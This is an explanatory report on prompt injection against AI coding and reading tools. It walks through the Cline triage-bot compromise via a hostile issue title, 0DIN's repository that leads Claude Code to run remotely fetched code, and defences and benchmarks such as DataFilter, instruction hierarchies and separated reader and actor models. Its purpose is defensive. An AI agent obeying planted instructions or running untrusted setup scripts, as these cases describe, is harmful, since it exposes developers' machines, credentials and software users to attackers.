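The timeline below combines Khan's and Cline's accounts with Bargury's investigation in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately. He writes again on January 8, January 18 and February 7 and gets no substantive reply. |
| January 28 | Somebody else opens an issue with a hostile title in Cline's real repository. |
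| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that Khan reads as a sign of tampering with the cache. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the bot and starts replacing its credentials. |
| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have Cline credentials that still work. Khan passes this on. |
| February 11 | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials. |
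| February 17, 11:26 | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool without permission. |
| February 17, 19:23 | Cline releases a clean version. |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm credential on February 9 and left the exposed one active. Its staff checked the deletion on a management page, which showed no active credentials because it didn't list the exposed one.

The attacker can't have got the idea from Khan's blog post, which came twelve days after the hostile issue, but may have got it from his testing. Khan says in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he tested on a copy of Cline's repository, not the original, but he told Bargury that the copy had been public. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity and found that its title closely followed Khan's tests. The attacker closed the issue and changed its title about five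 minutes after opening it, which left the maintainers little time to notice.

Bargury thinks this person, whose account no longer exists, was probably hunting for bug bounties. That is a reasonable guess, because the account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for that purpose, and the unauthorised release contained no malware.

The last link is also an inference. Nobody has published a log showing the bot acting on the January 28 title or the credential leaving Cline's systems, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method of the theft hasn't been publicly confirmed. Khan calls the bot the most obvious route. Given the copied title, the failed release jobs a few days later and a stolen credential that worked, a different route would be surprising.

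### What the 4,000 figure counts

The unauthorised release differed from the previous version only in its version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the chat-operated agent that PromptArmor had found leaking data through link previews. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. The number of developers who ended up with OpenClaw was probably smaller, although the figure is sometimes repeated as 4,000 developers' machines. One machine can download a package several times, and build servers and security scanners download packages too.

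Accounts differ on how bad that was. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that poses no security risk. Likhith calls it particularly dangerous to install on someone's computer without asking, because it runs permanently in the background with access to files and a terminal. He also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but Cline's script installed the latest version, which should have included the fix.

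Cline rated the incident as low severity, but Bargury objects that it was as serious as such incidents get. Cline's rating reflects the actual harm, which was small because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw. Bargury's assessment takes into account what the intruder could have done with the same credential. They could have installed a program that steals passwords, and it could have gone unnoticed for the same eight hours.

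StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release within 14 minutes. Cline's earlier releases had come from an automated process that attaches proof of where a package was built, but this one came from a user account and had no such proof. Cline already used this safer publishing method, but the old credential still worked.

### 0DIN's harmless-looking repository

Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, 0DIN, published a demonstration of an attack on a coding agent on June 25, 2026. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code reads the setup notes, installs the packages and tries to start the program, which stops and displays an error message with an instruction to run an initialisation step first. Claude Code runs that step, which starts a script that fetches a setting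 from the internet and executes it. The attacker controls the setting and so gets remote control of the machine with the developer's rights.

The developer sees a two-line message that the environment is ready. The attacker can read any keys stored on the machine and leave something on it to use later.

The harmful command was never in the repository, so the attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. But the script visibly executes whatever it receives from the internet, which is a well-known warning sign that should have stopped any reviewer who opened it. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in concluding that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. Their claim that each piece looks ordinary to somebody who isn't looking for trouble is more convincing, since many legitimate projects have a setup script and a program that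 refuses to start before setup.

They write that Claude Code opened a shell while trying to fix an error, without ever deciding to open one. They don't say how often the attack worked, which model was running, or exactly which permissions the developer had granted.

### Injection, or running untrusted code through an assistant?

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes the 0DIN attack as "indirect prompts" hidden in a repository, then says in the next paragraph that the repository contains no malicious instructions. Both descriptions are defensible, because the setup notes steered the model but were also instructions the developer wanted it to follow.

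One way to sort these cases is to compare the tool with a person doing the same job by hand. A maintainer who reads an issue title containing an order to install something doesn't install it, because sorting issues doesn't involve obeying them. The Cline bot obeyed such an order, so that was a prompt injection in the full sense. A developer who follows 0DIN's setup notes by hand gets the same error, runs the same step and ends up with the same compromised machine. The assistant made this faster and removed the moments when a person might have hesitated, but it still did what the developer asked.

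The developer's request also matters. If the developer had asked Claude Code only to explain the project, the request would not have called for the initialisation step. An agent that ran it anyway would have expanded its task because of a stranger's document, which is much closer to injection. Chang and colleagues' example of a document containing an instruction to send a report depends on the same difference.

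*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger showed in August 2026 that a request to summarise a web page could end with Claude Code running an attacker's code, and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. Willison (2026) first treated this as a prompt injection, but then accepted a reader's objection that it wasn't a classic one because the model never followed malicious instructions from the site. He instead described it as an attack on a confused environment.

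The label has practical consequences. A filter that looks for planted instructions, or a model trained to ignore them, could have helped Cline, but it would have found little to block or ignore in 0DIN's repository, where the instructions were normal and the harm came from the code. A vendor can also reasonably say that running a malicious project's setup script is the user's mistake, but this is less convincing when the vendor sells the agent as a way to set up projects without reading the script.

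### Keeping credentials out of the job that reads

After the incident, Cline removed its AI bots for sorting issues. According to Rizwan, any future ones will only be able to read and won't have a shell. Khan had recommended a slightly less drastic change, limiting the bot to reading files and making the few GitHub calls its job requires. Neither design relies on the model recognising a hostile title. A bot that can't run programs can still give an issue the wrong label, but it can't install a package.

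Cline also stopped using the shared cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. Khan argues that being sure what goes into a release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time. He also wanted test versions to have their own package names and credentials, so that an attacker who got into the nightly job couldn't publish a normal release.

Third, Cline got rid of permanent npm credentials. It now publishes only through the automated process, which links each release to a particular build. This would have made the theft much less useful, since the exposed credential still worked eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. It wouldn't protect the release job, because someone who can run code there during publishing may not need a permanent credential.

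The same principle is harder to follow on a developer's own computer. Keys for cloud services and code-hosting sites are often stored in files or settings that any program can read, because the developer's other tools need them. Rehberger advises keeping home directories and these keys away from the agent, and Willison endorses this advice.

### Approving what a command will do

The usual safeguard on a developer's machine is the permission prompt. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this figure doesn't prove that developers read the prompts carelessly.

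Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used the study to justify auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to agree would therefore have stopped

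$$\frac{937+6}{1053} \approx 89.6\%$$

of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the classifier managed alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and paid testers may protect a computer less carefully than its owner would, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Anthropic also says the classifier doesn't eliminate the risk, and recommends that users personally review actions before high-risk changes, such as changes to production systems.

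Help Net Security also reports a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That is an impressive result for attacks that try to get the model to disobey its user, but it is weaker evidence about attacks like 0DIN's, in which the model is doing what the user asked.

The commands in Anthropic's study were also obviously dangerous. In 0DIN's demonstration, the visible command was an ordinary initialisation step, so a person or classifier judging only that line would have had no good reason to refuse it. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore want agents to show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script fetches.

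This is the right information, but it is hard to provide. The attacker's server can return something harmless when the agent checks and something else a second later, so the agent would have to save what it fetched and run that exact copy. Scripts can also start other scripts, and few people will read 300 lines after approving fifty prompts. The agent could ask a shorter question instead, such as whether the setup may write outside the project's folder, read stored keys, or contact a server other than the package registry. For most projects the answer can be no, and the computer can enforce it without anyone understanding the script.

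### Isolated machines

Enforcing such limits requires running the agent in a sandbox, an environment that the operating system or a virtual machine separates from everything else. Rehberger recommends this for any coding agent that works unattended, together with monitoring and limits on which servers it can contact. If the agent in 0DIN's case had run in a sandboxed container, the attacker would have taken control of only that container, which would have held a copy of a public project and nothing worth stealing. If the container had been able to reach only the package registry, the attacker's remote-control connection would probably have failed.

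People avoid sandboxes because they take effort to use. Anthropic describes them as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. A developer who only wants to see whether a project works may spend longer setting up the sandbox than running the project.

They also have to be complete. Cline's bot ran on a temporary machine that GitHub discarded after each job, but the shared cache remained and carried the attacker's files into the next job. On a developer's computer, the project folder can carry an attack out of the sandbox in a similar way. Liu and colleagues showed that an AI code editor can be led to write harmful actions into source code, which has the developer's full rights if the developer later runs it outside the sandbox. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's changes before the files leave the sandbox.

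## What defences achieve for tools that read

Isolating the machine limits the damage a hijacked coding agent can do, but it doesn't help someone who only wants an accurate summary of a page. Developers of reading tools can delete planted instructions before the text reaches the model, or train the model to ignore them. They can also assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and build the application so that the model reading the content can't take any actions.

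### Deleting instructions before the model reads them

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, use a small language model to filter documents before the main model reads them. The filter receives the user's request together with the document and returns a copy without the planted instructions, which the main model then works from. The filter has to single out the planted instructions, because deleting every instruction would ruin most README files.

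The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and about 19,000 examples from a public training set. Each example has a request $u$ and a piece of text to go with it. To simulate an attack, they inserted the request from some other example into the text, and trained the filter to return the text as it was before. Training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta\left(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid u, x\right)$$

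where $x$ is the text with the insertion, $x_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the text without it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the filter, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that output. The insertion came at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random point in the rest. The training set also included every example with no insertion, so that the filter would learn to leave clean text alone.

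After deleting an instruction, early versions of the filter sometimes added an invented ending to the document, because language models are built to continue text. Wang and colleagues reduced this fault by adding training texts that stopped abruptly.

Giving the filter the user's request was important. A version without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for an agent with tools, but only by removing everything that looked like an instruction, including many harmless sentences.

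The table compares DataFilter with other defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the main model in the first and last columns. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the harmful tool call. The first column gives results for the most successful of four ready-made attacks. The adaptive figures come from a separate test.

| Defence | Ready-made attacks | Adaptive attacker | Tasks completed with no attack |
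|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Repeat the user's request after the document | 21.8% | 95% | 82.5% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 35.7% | 94% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 finds injections and software deletes them | 2.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% | 79.4% |

DataFilter is clearly the best of these defences against ready-made attacks, and it lowers usefulness by two percentage points. The researchers estimate that it adds about half a second to a GPT-4o task and 1% to the price.

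AgentDojo measures harmful actions, which a pure summariser can't take. The SEP benchmark is closer to a summariser's situation because it counts an attack as successful when the answer contains what the attacker requested in the planted instruction. With GPT-4o and no defence, the most successful of six attacks on SEP worked 35.9% of the time. With the DataFilter defence, none worked more than 3.4% of the time.

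### An attacker who knows about the filter

The 83% in the adaptive column is much higher than the 1.2% beside it because the attacks were produced differently. The ready-made attacks were the same for every defence, while the adaptive attacker was a program that used a powerful language model to revise its text repeatedly, with knowledge of the system and its defences. Wang and colleagues call this an unrealistic but useful worst case. They also tried a weaker form of adaptation, writing texts aimed at the filter itself, and at most 1% of those succeeded.

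A fixed set of attacks contains texts that worked on some earlier system. A defence trained or adjusted to beat such texts will do well on the set, and its remaining weaknesses are likely to lie outside the set. The fixed test doesn't cover those weaknesses, but an attacker who can see failures and try again will look for them. In other studies, adaptive attackers have broken many published defences that had near-perfect scores on fixed tests.

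In the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the planted text could look like a necessary step of the user's own task. This is a problem for documentation because the filter is supposed to keep whatever the request needs. If a developer asks how to install a library, a planted line naming a second required package looks like something to keep. A false comment about what a module does would probably pass too, because it contains no instruction.

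### Training a model to rank its instructions

DataFilter leaves the main model unchanged. The model's developer can instead train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks each part of the context. The developer's instructions usually rank highest, followed by the user's request, then web pages, files and tool results. When two parts conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

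A typical training example contains a request, a document, and an instruction that somebody has inserted into the document. Training rewards the answer that the model would have given without the insertion. In the notation of the standard definition, with $s$ for the system prompt, $u$ for the user's message, $d$ for the data and $x$ for the planted text, the aim is that

$$\mathrm{LLM}(s, u, d + x) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(s, u, d)$$

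for every $x$ an attacker might write. The training set also needs documents whose instructions the user does want followed, or the model would be no help with a recipe.

This aim is slightly wrong for a summariser, because a good summary of a page with a planted instruction may well mention the instruction. The closed models did so in about a quarter of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues.

The method needs a large supply of attacks to train on, and people write them slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained as an automated attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI had done something similar for its Atlas browser.

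The ranking remains a learned tendency, however much of this training a model gets. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style could influence a model more than the tag around it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that no major provider offered a robust model. They blamed competition over usefulness scores, which makes companies unwilling to give up any performance on ordinary tasks. The results developers published in 2026 are much better than that assessment suggests.

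### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results from a test of attacks on AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, built the test with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which try to make an agent leak data, destroy files, compromise a system or spend money.

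A single attempt against Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Among models not made by Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with 16.5% of attackers succeeding within fifteen attempts.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, though it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. The bigger limitation is that the 1,130 attacks were fixed in advance. People had found them by attacking other models, and Anthropic chose the ones that transferred well between models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

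It therefore also ran tests with attackers who could refine their text. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
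| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The browsing row uses auto mode, which adds the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The automated attacker in the coding test had trained on earlier models and not on Opus 5, so one that trained on Opus 5 might do better.

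The improvement over the previous model is large. In the browsing test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. The zero in the last row, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* uses for its headline, was measured on the product with auto mode on. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts when it was tested alone, but in none with auto mode on, so the added safeguards must account for most of the result. The sample of 129 scenarios is also fairly small. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of that size would still contain no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty.

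Little of this applies to false summaries. The 28 Gray Swan scenarios are about irreversible harmful actions, so a summary that praised a fraudulent shop wouldn't count as a success for the attacker. The action classifier in auto mode wouldn't block the summary either, because writing a misleading sentence isn't a tool call. The benchmarks also leave out slow attacks. Chu reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions through stored memory.

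Newer figures are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests. The indirect figure is the one that matters for a reading tool, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0% because the two companies used different attacks.

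Companies differ in how much they disclose. According to VentureBeat's comparison of documents from spring 2026, Anthropic tested four settings and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that applies the same tests to models from many companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within fifteen attacks, and that Anthropic's models ranked close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, but it also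 supplies attack tools to developers it rates, including Anthropic.

A gap between 2% and 94% makes the choice of model one of the most important security decisions for someone building a summariser. A company that hosts an open model to keep its documents private may lose most of the protection that training provides.

### Fifteen attempts instead of one

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

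$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for GPT-5.6 Sol and fifteen attempts, this gives

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15} \approx 0.376$$

or 37.6%. The measured figure was 20.0%. The formula also predicts too much for other models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

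| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The Opus 5 row is too rounded to prove anything, but the others aren't close. The formula goes wrong because $p$ is an average over scenarios that differ a great deal. Some are nearly hopeless for the attacker, and a hundred more attempts don't change that. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $m$ scenarios, then

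$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

with equality for $n>1$ only when all the rates are the same.

Anthropic's screen-control test is an extreme case. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%). If each success had been equally likely to fall in any of the 14 scenarios, roughly nine scenarios would have had at least one. All of them were in a single scenario, where attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The average therefore overstates the success rate in thirteen scenarios and understates it by a factor of 14 in the other. A developer whose product resembles that one scenario would underestimate the risk by relying on the average.

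The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chances, because it assumes that attempts are independent and the fifteenth is no better than the first. An attacker who can see the results of earlier attempts will improve. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This is a fair point about an agent inside a company, but it is less reassuring for a public summariser, which an attacker can test freely in advance.

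### One model reads and another acts

Filters and training make it less likely that a model obeys a stranger. Separation by design limits what happens when it does.

In the simplest arrangement, the application uses two models. One reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The other has tools and receives the user's request, but never receives the text. An ordinary program carries results between them. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a new bug report, to be saved in their notes. The model with tools plans to fetch the report, have the other model summarise it, call the result A, and save A in the notes. It refers to A by name without receiving its contents.

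An instruction in the bug report can still mislead the reading model. But the reading model can only write A, and the acting model doesn't read A, so the instruction never reaches anything that can open a file or send a message.

Using a separate model to read untrusted content protects the acting model only if the acting model never sees the reading model's output. Tenable's memory attack succeeded because ChatGPT read the answer from the separate model that had visited the page.

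An attacker can misdirect a tool's action without changing its plan. If the user asks for a private file to be sent to the contact named in a document, the reading model has to extract the address, and a planted instruction can make it extract the attacker's instead. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, also deals with this case. A model that sees only the user's request writes the plan as a short program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each action. A rule might block sending a private file to an address taken from a stranger's document unless the user consents.

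David C calls this one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. He also cites a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that sets out different architectures for different scenarios.

None of these checks depends on recognising hostile wording, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing. Wang and colleagues object that such designs need considerable work from the developer and suit only a limited set of tasks, because they struggle when the content is supposed to determine the next step. One example is "Follow the setup instructions in this README", since nobody can plan the steps before reading the file.

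In a lighter form of separation, the model chooses its tools before it reads anything. For a request to summarise emails, it might allow itself only the tool that reads emails. On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of the most effective ready-made attack from 42.5% to 6.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 68.0%. Some attacks presumably still succeeded because the harmful action used a tool the task needed anyway.

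Summarising fits separation unusually well. The steps are the same whatever the document contains, so there is little flexibility to lose.

### A repository summariser built this way

Suppose a company builds a tool for its developers. A developer names a public repository and asks the tool to save a summary and the project's licence in the team's notes.

1. The acting model receives the request and writes the plan. It gets no text from the repository.
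2. An ordinary program downloads the repository's files.
3. The reading model receives the files and a fixed question. It has no tools, and its context contains nothing private. It returns a licence from a list of 16 and a summary of up to 200 words.
4. The program checks that the licence is on the list, saves both results in the notes, and shows them to the developer as plain text, with no live links and no images.

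Now suppose the repository contains planted text, and the reading model obeys it completely:

| What the planted text asks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy a file from the company's private code | Fails, because the reading model can't open it |
| Run a setup script | Fails, because no step of the plan runs programs |
| Put private data in an image address | Fails, because the reading model has no private data and the display loads no images |
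| Report a more permissive licence | Succeeds, because the false answer is on the list |
| Describe a module that uploads files as harmless | Succeeds |
| Name a malicious package as a requirement | Succeeds |

The first three failures don't depend on how well the model resists injection. The design would also have stopped the thefts of private code from GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat.

All three successful attacks produced false statements. A stricter format helps with some of them. If the model must pick from a list of 16 licences, an attacker can choose among only 16 answers. The program could also identify the licence from the licence file without using a model. It could take the required packages from the project's dependency list and print them beside the summary, although an attacker who owns the repository can edit that list too.

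The summary itself can't be limited to a fixed list of answers, because the developer doesn't know what the project does and nobody can write down every possible answer in advance. The developer therefore has to read free text that the model wrote from untrusted files. A program can check the text's length and strip its links, but it generally can't check whether "optional error reporting" is a fair description of a module, because that requires understanding the code, which is the task the developer gave the model.

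The tool could instead help the developer check its claims by linking each one to the lines of code behind it. The program would build these links itself so that the model can't insert its own. This helps only if the developer reads the code and not just its comments.

The separation also has to hold when the developer follows up on the summary. If the developer replies "install what it recommends", the acting model needs the summary to identify the package, so the stranger's words reach a model with tools. The same happens if the application copies the summary into a chat history that the acting model reads, or if a colleague's coding agent later opens team notes that contain it. A careful design would keep the stored summary marked as untrusted and ask the developer to name the package.

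### What the official guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cites that ranking and gives advice under four headings.

Developers and the people who own the risk should know that some risk of prompt injection will remain whatever product they use. For secure design, David C wants ordinary software to enforce rules on what the system can do, and he considers these rules more important than trying to keep hostile text away from the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.

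His third heading is making attacks harder. Marking which part of the input is data helps somewhat, as does training. He is wary of blocking known bad phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. DataFilter is more sophisticated than a list of phrases, but its 83% under an adaptive attacker is consistent with his warning.

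The last heading is monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine their text, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. Because a summariser makes few tool calls, its operator could instead look for an account that requests dozens of summaries of the same page while the page keeps changing slightly.

David C worries that prompt injection could follow the same path as SQL injection if developers add language models to most applications without planning for such attacks. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

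### Disagreement about permanence

In December 2025, David C and OpenAI both doubted that anyone would ever fully fix prompt injection. Seven months later, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved it in browsers. Wang and colleagues don't expect larger models alone to solve the problem, but they consider training for robustness promising in the long term.

Part of this disagreement is about what would count as a solution. A parameterised query comes with a guarantee that no test result for a language model can match. The success rate of attacks can still fall low enough to tolerate, as it has with spam, where people accept that filters are imperfect. Without added safeguards, the rate fell from 31.5% to 3.7% between two Anthropic models released about two months apart, which is evidence for the optimists.

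Whether an attack's success rate is low enough depends on how many people one text can reach and how much harm each success does. At 0.2% per attempt, a hostile page that a million assistants read would succeed about 2,000 times on average. Most people would call the problem solved if each success only produced an irrelevant summary about corn, but not if each one emptied a bank account.

The optimists' evidence is also almost entirely about the actions models take. It shows that models have become much better at refusing to send a stranger the user's files, but not that they have become better at noticing a false comment in a repository.
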